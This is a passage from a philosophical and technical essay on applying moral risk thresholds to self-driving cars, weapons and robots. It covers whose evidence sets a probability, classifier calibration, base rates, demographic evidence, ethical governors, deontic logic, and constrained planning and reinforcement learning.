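The two together give no guidance when every option exceeds the threshold. Suppose the car's brakes fail, and every path open to it has more than a 1% chance of killing somebody. One path carries a 20% risk and the other 60%. A fixed threshold forbids both and does not distinguish between them, which is one of Lee-Stronach's objections to rules that judge an act only by its own risk. The car will still take one of the paths, so the rule needs an instruction for this case. Ranking the paths by their risk of killing someone would select the one with the 20% risk. This ranking is far less extreme here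 than as a general rule, because the car can no longer avoid a serious risk.

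## What counts as the evidence, and whose it is

All the rules for uncertain cases start from p, the chance that an act would breach a constraint. An evidence-relative standard can't be applied until someone specifies which evidence determines p. Jill, the doctor, has most of her evidence in her own head. A self-driving car's evidence is divided among its classifier, its recordings, the manufacturer's files and the people who run the service, and these sources can support very different values of p.

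### One death and five bodies of evidence

Suppose that on a wet night a driverless taxi kills a man lying in its lane under a dark raincoat. Slowing down would have delayed the taxi by five seconds. Investigators later find five things.

1. **The machine's internal estimate.** The classifier gave the shape a one in ten million chance of being a person. Its training pictures included almost nobody lying down.
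2. **The sensor data.** A competently trained classifier puts the chance at 3% when it processes the same images.
3. **Better sensors.** A thermal camera, which the manufacturer had chosen not to fit, would have raised the chance to 99%.
4. **The manufacturer's test records.** In trials on wet nights, one in 200 of the shapes that the classifier labelled as bags was a person.
5. **The operator's knowledge.** The taxi company had only a summary, which gave an average for all weathers of one such mistake per million shapes.

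With a threshold of 0.1%, the verdict on driving on changes with the evidence.

| Evidence | Chance of a person | Driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal estimate | 1 in 10 million | Permissible |
| Sensor data | 3% | Wrong |
| Better sensors | 99% | Wrong |
| Test records | 0.5% | Wrong |
| Operator's knowledge | 1 in a million | Permissible |

The internal estimate is the worst candidate. If it counted as the evidence, a manufacturer could make more killings permissible by training its classifier badly. The estimate is a conclusion that the software drew from the evidence, like Jill's mistaken certainty after she skimmed the literature, and treating it as the evidence brings back the belief-relative standard. A badly trained model also deserves no credit when it happens to be right. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a soldier who correctly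 takes someone for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him, but is right only by luck, since the organisation treats fighters too.

The sensor data are a better candidate, but an image doesn't support any particular probability until somebody interprets it. The 3% is what a competently made system could have calculated from the images in the time available. The standard of competence should depend on what other manufacturers achieve and what it would cost to do better, but not on hindsight, because a classifier built ten years later might calculate a 60% chance from the same images.

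If the evidence included what every sensor that could have been fitted would have shown, the evidence-relative standard would become the fact-relative one, since a perfect sensor would reveal the facts. The missing thermal camera in the earlier case therefore counts against the manufacturer, not the planner, and how much it counts depends partly on the camera's price. But the test records already existed. The manufacturer could have programmed the car to treat "bag" on a wet night as a 0.5% chance of a person, so it cannot claim that this evidence was unavailable.

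An operator can also have evidence that the machine lacks. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* discusses missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in their search area and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If a commander fires such a missile where both kinds of transmitter are present and it hits the civilian one, the missile has worked as designed, but the commander knew or should have known that both were there.

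In the taxi case, the manufacturer knew about wet nights in general and the operator knew that this night was wet, but neither put the two facts together. Dividing up the work should not reduce what counts as their evidence. If we treat the machine and the people behind it as one system, as Asaro recommends, anything one of them knew and could easily have passed on in time counts as available to all of them. Whether any particular employee is to blame is a separate question.

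### From a classifier's score to a probability

A classifier usually gives each category a score between 0 and 1, but that score may not be the probability that the category is correct. Training only adjusts the scores to fit the training pictures, so among new shapes that score 0.03 for "person", more or fewer than 3% may be people. Neural networks also tend to give scores closer to 0 or 1 than their accuracy justifies.

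To check calibration, engineers take a set of detections whose true category they know and sort them into bins by score. For each bin b, they compare the average score with the share of detections that were correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − average score in b|

where n_b is the number of detections in the bin and N is the total. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 detections have an average score of 0.9 but only 80% are correct, while the other 400 have an average score of 0.3 and 30% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

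Engineers can then correct the scores without retraining the detector. One method, isotonic regression, fits a rising curve that converts each score into the frequency observed in a set of labelled cases. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested this on a camera detector and a lidar detector, which measures distance with laser pulses. They also tested a version that accounts for how closely each object's internal representation resembles those of correctly detected objects in the training data. They fitted the corrections on ordinary driving data, then tested them on similar data and on data with artificial faults and bad weather. Separately, they trained and corrected the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore. The table gives the calibration errors in percentage points.

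| Detector and test data | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, with familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, ordinary data | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Camera, corrupted data | 13.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Lidar, ordinary data | 15.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Lidar, corrupted data | 22.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 10.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

The corrections still helped when conditions changed, but the remaining error was more than twice as large on corrupted data as on ordinary data. Measuring familiarity made little difference on the corrupted data and a larger difference in Singapore.

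Even the best of these results would not validate a 3% estimate for a shape in the road. An average error of 1.8 points is large compared with 3%, and the errors at some scores may be much larger than the average. The evaluation also used only detections scoring at least 0.05, so it would have excluded a shape with a score of 0.03. An engineer applying a threshold of 0.1% has to check calibration among very low scores, which takes a great deal of data because people are rare there.

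Good calibration does not make a classifier informative either. If 3% of the shapes on a road are people, a classifier that gives every shape a 3% chance of being a person is perfectly calibrated, but it does not distinguish people from bags, so the car would have to brake for every bag.

### People the detector never reports

A more serious limitation is that calibration error covers only the objects a detector reports. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime pictures and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. One of them, YOLO11m, had a lower calibration error at night (1.4 points) than on clear days (2.1 points), but the share of people it found fell from 55% to 36%. The people it missed didn't affect the calibration error because the detector gave them no scores.

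Another detector, Faster R-CNN, found slightly more people at night, 39%, although its calibration error was about 26 points. A third, DETR, found only 31% of people at night, and its calibration error rose from 44 points on clear days to 58 at night. These results show that even a well-calibrated detector can miss most of the people in front of it. They do not measure how often a commercial car misses pedestrians, because the detectors had no night-time training and used single camera images. The clear and night pictures also came from different collections, so darkness may not explain the whole decline.

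In a small preliminary study, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured how many more false alarms a detector produces when it is set to miss fewer objects. They set the cut-off, the lowest score at which the detector reports an object, so that it missed no more than 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed between 28% and 36% at the same cut-off. Lowering the cut-off could bring the misses back to 20%, but the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. Software that processes the detector's output can filter out many false alarms by comparing successive images, but a car that braked for even a few of them would hardly be usable.

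Taylor and colleagues propose choosing the cut-off by stating how many false alarms, λ, one would accept to avoid one miss. If a detection has a probability p of being real, discarding it has an expected cost of λp and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The detector should therefore keep it when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If λ is 10, the detector discards everything below about 9%, including the shape with a 3% chance of being a person. To pass that shape on to the planner, λ would have to be at least 33. λ therefore sets a risk threshold, which takes effect before the planner can apply any moral constraint. Taylor and colleagues also point out that a miss leaves no trace while the car is running. The car can't tell from its own list of detected objects that somebody is missing.

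### Unfamiliar objects and sensors that fail together

A classifier trained on ten categories has no suitable label for an object from an eleventh. If a man in a carnival costume appears, it may give a high score to whichever category he most resembles. Measuring how familiar an input is can help, but Beemelmanns and colleagues tested this on changed conditions and a new city, not on new kinds of object. An unfamiliar object may have no tested probability, and a cautious system should then use the highest probability that the evidence allows.

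If a classifier's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So engineers who have tested a classifier on 3,000 people in carnival costumes without an error can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 such people. If they have tested it on 30, they can rule out only error rates above about 10%. They would need about three million error-free tests to support an error rate of one in a million.

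Adding sensors can make up for the weaknesses of one, but only if the sensors fail at different times. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of people. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. Now suppose that 2% of encounters happen in thick fog, and that each sensor misses half the people there and nobody elsewhere. Each sensor's test record would still show a 1% miss rate overall. But even if their misses within the fog are independent, both miss the same person in 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of encounters, or once in 200, which is 50 times as often.

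Radar would help more than a second camera here because it works better in bad weather. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends more generally that engineers judge redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than the number of sensors. But fog is only one possible common cause. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort faults into hardware, environmental, alignment and software faults, and combinations of faults. They add that software for merging sensor data can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. The car may then go on driving as if it had three good sources of evidence when it has two.

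An enemy can also be the common cause of what several sensors report. Devitt imagines a soldier in a tank who relies on a data feed that the enemy has secretly taken over. The false feed shows civilians in front of her target, and by coincidence there really are civilians there. She would have had equally good reason to believe the feed if it had shown an empty street, and several sensors reporting through it would have given her no further evidence.

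### When most alarms are false

Even when a detector's error rates are known, the probability that it has found what it looks for also depends on the base rate, which is how common that thing is among everything it scans. Suppose a weapon's software flags 95% of fighters and 2% of everyone else. The manufacturer tests it on a group in which 10% are fighters, and an army then uses it in a town where 1% are. The results for every 10,000 people are as follows.

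| | Test group, 10% fighters | Town, 1% fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 950 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Others flagged | 180 of 9,000 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 950 / 1,130 = 84% | 95 / 293 = 32% |

The software is no worse at recognising fighters in the town, but there are many more people there for it to flag by mistake. If the army assumes that a flag there is right 84% of the time, it will put a flagged person's chance of being innocent at 16% when it is really 68%.

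The same calculation is quicker with odds. A flag is 95 / 2 = 47.5 times as likely for a fighter as for anyone else. This is the likelihood ratio, now a common measure of the relevance of evidence in trials, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. In the town the odds start at 1 to 99, so they become 47.5 to 99, which is again a probability of about 32%.

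For a car, the danger comes from shapes that its software does not flag as people. Suppose the software has the same error rates and people make up 10% of the shapes in the road. It misses 50 people and correctly clears 8,820 other shapes, so the chance that a cleared shape is a person is 50 / 8,870, or about 0.56%. If only 1% of the shapes are people, the chance is about 0.05%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the car is therefore permitted to drive over a cleared shape where people make up 1% of the shapes, but not where they make up 10%.

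Probabilities that pass a calibration check in one place can be wrong in another, even if the sensors work equally well in both. The manufacturer usually knows the error rates and the operator is more likely to know the local base rate, so they need to share what they know to work out the right probabilities.

### Slowing down and looking again

Engineers can value a car's second look at an uncertain shape in the same way as Jill's drug test. The value of information is the expected result of the best plan that includes looking, minus the expected result of the best plan that doesn't. Looking has value only if it could change what the car does, so learning a person's age has no value if the car will stop anyway.

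For the earlier planner, which counts hitting a person as 10,000 minutes of delay, driving on at a 3% risk costs 300 minutes. Stopping and waiting for remote help costs 4. Slowing down to look again costs five seconds, and if the car then recognises a person it stops and waits. Suppose that the second look misses one person in 1,000 and never mistakes a bag for a person. The expected cost of looking, in minutes, is about

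0.08 + 0.03 × 4 + 0.03 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 0.5

A second look is therefore worth about 3.5 minutes compared with stopping at once, which is the best choice if the car can't look again. But if the second look misses one person in ten, the last term rises to 30 and the car should stop at once. A second look with the same camera from the same angle may be that poor, because whatever misled the classifier the first time is still there. Getting closer, changing the angle or turning on brighter lights is worth more than running the software again on nearly identical images.

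Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* gives a rule for when to stop looking for evidence. People and institutions can't keep track of every possibility, so they settle some questions and then reason as if the answers were certain. Bolinger argues that this is rational only if new evidence is unlikely to change the estimate much and the remaining doubt makes no difference to any decision the agent can expect to face.

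A classifier that passes on only the label "bag" has settled the question in this sense. At 3% it breaks the second condition, because a planner given the 3% figure would slow down. After a single blurred image, it probably breaks the first as well. The same label would be harmless in software that only counts litter for the council. Whether a module may discard its uncertainty depends on how other parts of the system will use its output.

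Sometimes the right response to poor evidence is to give up the task. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target with its own camera, a human operator and separate intelligence. If the drone loses its communications, only the camera is left, and Devitt suggests it may then have to withdraw. The machine could instead hand the decision to a person, but this improves the evidence only if that person has information the machine lacks and enough time to use it.

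The duty to gather evidence has limits because looking can also harm people, and any decision about whether to look further should take those harms into account. A car that stops on a motorway to examine a bag endangers the drivers behind it. A drone that circles over a village for a week may reveal who lives there, but everyone in the village spends that week with a drone overhead.

### Whether to use age, sex or dress

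Some evidence may be objectionable even if it is predictive. If most fighters in a region are young men, a weapon's software will identify fighters more accurately if it takes age and sex into account. On an evidence-relative view of rights, a harmless young man then seems to have a weaker right not to be killed than his grandmother.

Bolinger (2019), in *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions*, examines this worry in cases of individual self-defence. She rejects the argument that someone who knows the crime statistics for a group does not wrong an innocent member by mistaking him for an attacker. She gives several replies, each meant to hold even if the previous ones fail.

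One reply is that it is hard to say which group's statistics are relevant to a given person. Everyone belongs to countless groups, including one made up of themselves and 99 murderers, but the 99% share of murderers in that group is no evidence that the remaining member is a murderer. Using a group's statistics requires a reason to think membership is connected with the behaviour in question, for example that people inclined to violence choose to join. A trained classifier picks out features because they matched its training data, and often nobody can explain why those features are connected with the behaviour.

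Another reply is that the base rate of violence among men is low. Men committed 79% of violent crimes in the United States in 2015, but even if every crime had a different perpetrator, only about 0.6% of men committed one. That figure also covers a whole year, whereas a defender needs to know whether this man is about to attack her. The reply is strong on an ordinary street but, as Bolinger allows, weak in a war zone, because in some places a large share of the men may be fighters.

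She also argues that using a visible trait creates a new wrong. If people treat men with a certain appearance as dangerous, an innocent man with that appearance faces a greater risk of attack wherever he goes. The more predictive the statistic is, the more people will rely on it and the more risk he will face, so the added wrong should cancel out the gain in accuracy. Bolinger does not show that it always does, and there is no obvious reason why it should. But the argument is stronger against software than against individual defenders, because a single program can apply the same prejudice in every weapon an army owns.

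Her last reply is the most important for a theory of rights. A man cannot choose his age, his sex or how other men behave, so these facts should not decide whether he keeps his right not to be killed. Someone who deliberately wears a violent gang's badge is different, because he has invited others to treat him as a member. Clothing can matter in the same way if it is a deliberate signal, as a uniform is but an ordinary dark coat is not. In *Targeting people* (2019), the British campaign group Article 36 similarly argues that traits people cannot easily change, such as sex, are especially hard to justify as grounds for attack, unlike certain insignia.

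This reply creates a problem for evidence-relative theories. If a man's own choices determine whether he keeps his right, then the right does not depend only on other people's evidence. Bolinger admits that this is some reason to prefer a different theory. A mixed theory seems more plausible. On that theory, the evidence determines how likely a man is to be innocent, but only certain kinds can justify acting against him.

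The restriction applies only to evidence used to reduce someone's protection. A car that slows down more for small figures, because children are more likely to run into the road, also relies on a statistic about age. But as long as the car still takes proper care around adults, nobody is less protected as a result, so nobody has the young man's complaint.

### Evidence about the individual

A well-known legal puzzle tests whether a high probability is ever enough to convict someone. Ninety-five of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and the other five refuse to join in. A camera records this, but nobody can identify the five. The chance that any given prisoner took part is 95%, yet it seems wrong to convict him on that basis. In a second case, a single prisoner attacks a guard, and a witness who is right 85% of the time identifies one of the prisoners as the attacker. Convicting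 that prisoner seems acceptable, although the probability is lower.

The witness's evidence, like the camera's, depends on a statistic, namely how often such witnesses are right. Reliance on statistics therefore doesn't explain why only the witness seems to provide evidence about the individual. Bolinger accepts this and explains the difference by what is at stake. A policy of convicting people for belonging to a group puts every innocent member at risk, whereas evidence that traces back to a person's own voluntary behaviour can weaken his complaint about a mistake. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* gives a reason based more directly on rights. Anyone who puts others at risk of harm owes them a settled concern not to harm them wrongfully, and a state that convicts on statistics alone leaves open a possibility of innocence that it may not ignore.

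Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, defends the opposite view for some civil cases. For example, a patient injured by a drug that several companies sold may be unable to prove whose product injured her. If courts insist on individual evidence, she gets nothing, and Ross argues that this can be a serious injustice. The argument is convincing for compensation, which a court can divide among the companies and correct later. It gives much less support to killing somebody on the basis of a statistic, because a death cannot be reversed.

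For a weapon, the need for individual evidence conflicts with the need for accurate probabilities. Ignoring the base rate led the army in the town to trust its software far too much. But suppose that 95% of the men in a camp are fighters, and that the software may approve an attack when the target's chance of innocence is below 10%. It could then approve an attack on any man in the camp before its sensors had collected any evidence about him, because his chance of innocence is only 5%. Leaving out the base rate would prevent this, but it would make the probabilities wrong.

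A better solution is to use two tests. The estimate of p should use all the relevant evidence, including base rates. The weapon may attack only if p is low enough and there is also strong evidence of something this particular man has done, such as firing a weapon. The evidence about the man in the camp fails the second test even though it passes the first. The second test would not apply to a car, because its driving is never justified by somebody having lost the right not to be run over.

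Engineers can't satisfy the second test just by deleting age and sex from the inputs, because height and gait reveal much the same information. They can check whether the software still relies on sex, for example, by giving it pairs of recordings in which a man and a woman do the same thing in the same place. If the software approves an attack on the man but not on the woman, it is relying on his sex or on something closely connected with it.

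## Building the constraint into software

Once people have agreed on a threshold and on what counts as evidence, an engineer still has to write code that picks an action several times a second. The code must return an action even when every available one breaks a rule. It must also work from probabilities, even if the rule refers to facts.

### When no plan satisfies every constraint

A planner that uses the cost, J, only to rank paths that break no hard constraint has both a moral and a numerical advantage over one that relies on huge penalties. If one penalty is a million times larger than the other costs, tiny changes in the readings can make the steering change abruptly.

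Hard constraints cause a different problem. Suppose a lorry is parked in the lane and the car may never cross the centre line. The car stops behind the lorry and stays there, which lengthens the obstruction for other drivers. If a pedestrian steps out when every possible path breaks some constraint, the planner finds no solution and gives the car no path to follow.

The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which the planner may break at a price. "Keep at least one metre from a pedestrian" becomes

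distance + s ≥ 1, with s ≥ 0

where s, called the slack, is the size of the breach in metres. The planner then minimises J + w × s. The designers can rank their constraints through the weight w, with the largest weight for pedestrians, a smaller one for other vehicles and a smaller one still for the centre line. If the constraint caps a probability, the slack is the amount by which the risk exceeds the cap.

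A soft constraint is a penalty that the planner weighs against J, so if w is too small, the planner may break the constraint even when it could satisfy it. Suppose the car can pass a pedestrian at the required one metre by swerving sharply, which adds 8 points to J, or at 0.6 metres by steering smoothly, which adds 3. The smooth path has a slack of 0.4, so its total is 3 + 0.4w. If w is 10, the total is 7, and the planner passes her at 0.6 metres. Only a weight above 12.5 prevents this, and another street may need a larger one.

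A safer design first finds the paths that breach the constraints least, weighting breaches by their seriousness, and then picks the one with the lowest J. If some paths break no constraint, the design chooses only among those, as it would with hard constraints. If every path breaks a constraint, the car takes the one with the least serious breach, as the car with failed brakes did when it chose a 20% risk over a 60% risk.

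### Filtering out forbidden actions

Engineers can also put the constraint in a separate module that checks what the planner proposes. The best-known early example is a design for autonomous weapons in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009), by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, who built and demonstrated a prototype. The governor sits between the planning software and the weapon. It intercepts each proposed use of lethal force and blocks it if it would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when its forces may shoot. Each constraint has a logical form that a computer can check. When the governor intervenes, it must notify the planner, so that the planner can look for another option, and warn the human operator about the possible breach.

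Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department would use the design. Other researchers took up the general idea of programming ethics into machines, and *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) found 49 papers describing 48 such machines. A governor is easy to inspect because its rules are in one place. But it relies on the software's description of the target, so a strike on a school bus can pass every check if the classifier labels the bus as a tank.

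Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) developed a more general filter in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*. Their example is a hospital robot that looks after three patients and can either answer a patient's request or recharge its battery. If the robot only maximised expected utility, it might leave a patient who needed resuscitation to recharge, so that it could save more patients later. Baum and colleagues think it should not do this, partly because nobody who saw this happen would trust the robot again.

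1. List the available actions.
2. Find the moral principles that apply in the present situation.
3. Keep only the principles with the highest rank. Several may share that rank.
4. Keep only the actions that all of these principles permit.
5. Choose the remaining action with the highest expected utility, and pick at random if there is a tie.

One principle requires the robot to answer any urgent request. Another requires it to recharge if the request is minor and the battery is too low for the task and the journey back to the charging station. In all other cases it may do either. If principles of equal rank conflict, the fourth step can leave the robot with no action to take. Baum and colleagues reply that designers who want the robot never to stop must choose principles that cannot conflict in this way. They do not settle what the robot should do if the principles conflict anyway.

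A more basic difficulty is that the designers withhold from the robot whether a request is urgent, because patients might exaggerate to get faster service. The robot therefore has only probabilities, but its principles refer to the actual situation. As Baum and colleagues point out, the filter presupposes perfect knowledge of the world's current state, and perhaps also of what each action would lead to. An engineer could run the filter on the most likely kind of request, but this would repeat the mistake of having the classifier pass on only the label "bag".

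Baum and colleagues propose that the robot should instead argue by cases. For every kind of request it might be facing, and every principle that would then apply, the software generates an argument for or against an action. The argument's strength depends on the probability of the case and the importance of the principle. Suppose the battery is low and there is a 10% chance that the patient needs resuscitation and a 90% chance that he wants a glass of water. Suppose also that the principle about urgent requests has an importance of 20, the one about recharging has an importance of 1, and strength is probability times importance. The arguments for answering then have a strength of 0.1 × 20 = 2 and those for recharging 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot answers. If the chance of an emergency were 4%, the strengths would be 0.8 and 0.96, and it would recharge.

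This is very close to the rule that gives each breach a finite weight. The filter was supposed to replace weighing with firm prohibitions, but under uncertainty it still has to weigh. Baum and colleagues allow for stricter versions, in which even a tiny chance that a principle applies is decisive, but these would make the robot as overcautious as the ambulance that crawls through the streets. The method has one clear advantage over an ordinary cost function, which is that the software can store its arguments, so anyone who asks why the robot left can read which possibilities it considered and how much each one counted.

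### Betting on a hidden coin

The filter fails because its principles are fact-relative and its inputs are not. Logicians have tried to keep the two apart by giving each kind of "ought" its own symbol and its own rules of inference. Much of this work responds to three puzzles by the philosopher John Horty, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, describe. Someone places a coin on a table and hides it. A second person may bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet, with these winnings:

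| Puzzle | Correct bet | Wrong bet | No bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €10 | €0 | €5 |
| Second | €10 | €0 | €10 |
| Third | €10 | €0 | €0 |

Horty's original theory belongs to a family called *stit* logic, short for "sees to it that". It represents the future as a branching tree and gives each complete path through the tree a value. An action narrows the paths that remain possible. A person ought to bring about whatever is common to all the best actions open to her in her actual situation.

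In the first puzzle, the best action is to bet on heads if the coin shows heads and on tails if it shows tails. Either way the best action is a bet, so the bettor knows that she ought to bet, although this means giving up a certain €5. She is like Jill, who knows that the best drug is B or C. In the second puzzle, a correct bet is as good as not betting, so the theory does not imply that she ought to avoid betting, although that is the only sure way to get €10. In the third, she knows that she ought to win but cannot ensure that she does.

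Ramírez Abarca and Broersen keep Horty's "ought", which they call objective, and add a subjective one that compares actions across every situation the bettor cannot distinguish from her own. In these puzzles, one action beats another if it does at least as well whichever way the coin lies, and better in at least one case. She subjectively ought to do whatever all the unbeaten actions have in common. In the first puzzle, no action beats another, so she has no subjective duty to bet or to refrain. In the second, not betting beats both bets, so she ought not to bet. In the third, either bet beats not betting, so she ought to bet, but it no longer follows that she ought to win.

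Despite what its name may suggest, the subjective "ought" depends on what the agent knows, not on her opinions, so it is closer to the evidence-relative standard than to the belief-relative one. But probabilities do not affect it. If the bettor were 99% sure of heads, betting on heads in the first puzzle would have an expected value of €9.90, yet there would still be nothing she subjectively ought to do.

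Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's later paper, *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), added a third, belief-based "ought". It requires whatever all the actions with the highest expected value have in common, with expected value calculated from the agent's own probabilities. The paper illustrates this with a case inspired by the 1982 film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is safe on an empty stomach and deadly after a meal. The patient has eaten, but because of a mistake in his chart the doctor doesn't know this. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 1 if his stomach is empty and −1 if he has eaten, and refusing is worth 0. Suppose the doctor puts the chance of an empty stomach at 90%.

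| Kind of "ought" | Giving the anaesthetic | Refusing | What she ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | −1, because he has eaten | 0 | Refuse |
| Subjective | 1 or −1 | 0 | Neither is required |
| Belief-based | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | 0 | Give it |

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think that the belief-based verdict, together with the mistaken chart, gives a good reason to excuse the doctor for the death. The three verdicts differ as they should, but the belief-based one depends on the model's implausible assumption that a death is no worse than a successful anaesthetic is good. If a death is more than nine times as bad as a success is good, the doctor ought to refuse on the belief-based reading, and few doctors would accept a 10% chance of killing a patient who could wait.

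The logic also accepts probabilities from any source, so the belief-based "ought" matches the evidence-relative standard only if the probabilities are what a competent system would have calculated. It even lets the probability of a full stomach depend on what the doctor does. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen have a variant in which she subjectively ought to give the anaesthetic but the belief-based "ought" requires her to refuse, which is possible only because of that dependence. An engineer should rule out such dependence, since braking does not affect whether the shape ahead is a person.

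*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) uses the same tools to distinguish between causing something, causing it knowingly, and causing it knowingly and on purpose. The doctor caused the outcome unknowingly.

### Planning with a cap on risk

A filter can work under uncertainty if its rules refer to probabilities the machine can calculate. A chance constraint, like the one in Shah and colleagues' planner, caps the probability of a breach.

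When the uncertainty is about a person's position, engineers often turn the cap into a safety margin. Suppose a car's error in measuring a pedestrian's sideways position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. To keep the chance of contact at 0.1%, the car has to stay 3.09 standard deviations, or about 0.93 metres, from the pedestrian's measured position. If the engineers assume only that the average error is zero and the standard deviation is correct, the margin given by Cantelli's inequality is 31.6 standard deviations, or about 9.5 metres. The difference of more than eight metres comes from the assumption of a normal distribution, which is hardest to check for the rare large errors that matter most here.

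If the doubt is about what an object is, the planner also has to account for what later sensor readings might show. A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step action in which each action leads from the current state to possible next states with given probabilities. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the state is hidden. The planner keeps a probability for every possible state, updates these after each reading, and works out in advance what to do after every reading it might receive.

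For the shape in the road, the hidden state is either "person" or "bag", and the probability of "person" is 3%. Suppose that each further look takes five seconds, that the car mistakes a person for a bag 10% of the time and a bag for a person 5% of the time, and that these errors are independent. Whenever a look indicates a person, the car stops for remote help, which takes four minutes.

| Plan | Risk of hitting a person | Average delay |
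|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 3% | 0 seconds |
| Look once more, drive on if it looks like a bag | 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.3% | 23 seconds |
| Look up to twice more, drive on if it looks like a bag both times | 0.03 × 0.1² = 0.03% | 39 seconds |
| Stop and wait | 0 | 240 seconds |

The fastest plan in the table that meets a 1% cap is to look once more, and the fastest that meets a 0.1% cap is to look up to twice more. If whatever misled the first look also misleads the second, the two-look plan has the same 0.3% risk as the one-look plan, and under the 0.1% cap the car should stop and wait.

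A cap on the plan as a whole leaves a loophole. Looking once more carries a risk of only 0.3%, so under the 1% cap a planner that minimizes delay can use the rest of the allowance to save time. It could drive straight on in a random quarter of such encounters and look once more in the others. The total risk would be 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 0.3% = 0.975%, which is below the cap, and the average delay would fall by about six seconds. This plan is mathematically sound, and the best plans under constraints of this kind are often partly random. But it is morally absurd, because in a quarter of cases the car drives at a shape with a 3% chance of being a person, as if there were no constraint.

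Engineers can close the loophole by applying the cap again just before the car drives on, to the risk given everything it has observed by then. One reading of "bag" reduces the chance of a person to about 0.32%, and a second reduces it to about 0.03%, so the plans that look again still pass under their respective caps, while the random plan fails. The extra check also fits the idea that the claim belongs to whoever is in the road now, who gains nothing from the car's caution on other nights.

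The number of possible sequences of readings limits the method in practice. If each look could produce ten different readings, six looks could produce a million sequences, so real planners have to use approximations. An approximate plan may then exceed a cap that the exact plan would have stayed within.

### Learning to act within a constraint

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy, which is its choice of action in each state, by seeking higher rewards rather than following a plan someone wrote. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the moral constraint separate from the reward. The reward represents the agent's mission, and the constraint is a formula such as "with a probability of at least 0.85, reach the goal without first entering a hazard". They use a probabilistic version of stit logic to connect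 these formulas to duties.

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint. It goes through the states one by one, lists the actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough, and switches to one of them only if that raises the expected reward. They offer a proof that it ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and can't be improved by any single permitted change. There may still be a better policy that can be reached only by making several changes at once.

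In one of the two test models, which had four states, the algorithm found the best permitted policy after four steps and raised the expected reward from 69.98 to 71.05. In the other, a grid with six states where a robot had to avoid a hazard on its way to a goal, it stopped at an inferior policy. Letting the algorithm make some random changes helped, but even at the best setting only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

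The algorithm may also have a gap. Its listed steps test an action by the probability of compliance from the state in which the agent takes it, so they do not seem to ensure that the probability measured from the starting point meets the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and a robot has a 0.9 chance of getting safely from its starting point to a junction. A slow route from the junction always reaches the goal, and a faster one reaches it with a probability of 0.85. The faster route passes the test at the junction, but taking it makes the probability of success from the starting point 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which breaks the constraint. This is the agglomeration problem within one journey. A check of the finished policy would catch the error, and Makarova and Abbas included such a check in their experiments.

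Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, tested constraints on a larger scale. They simulated a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones, each measuring four cells by four. A user told the vehicle to rescue one particular victim. Each victim had a deadline of 45 time units, and the vehicle could carry two people at once. Entering a hazard zone broke a norm. Five designs ran through the same 1,000 random scenarios, first with a time penalty for crossing hazards and then without one. The table gives the results without the penalty.

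| Design | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

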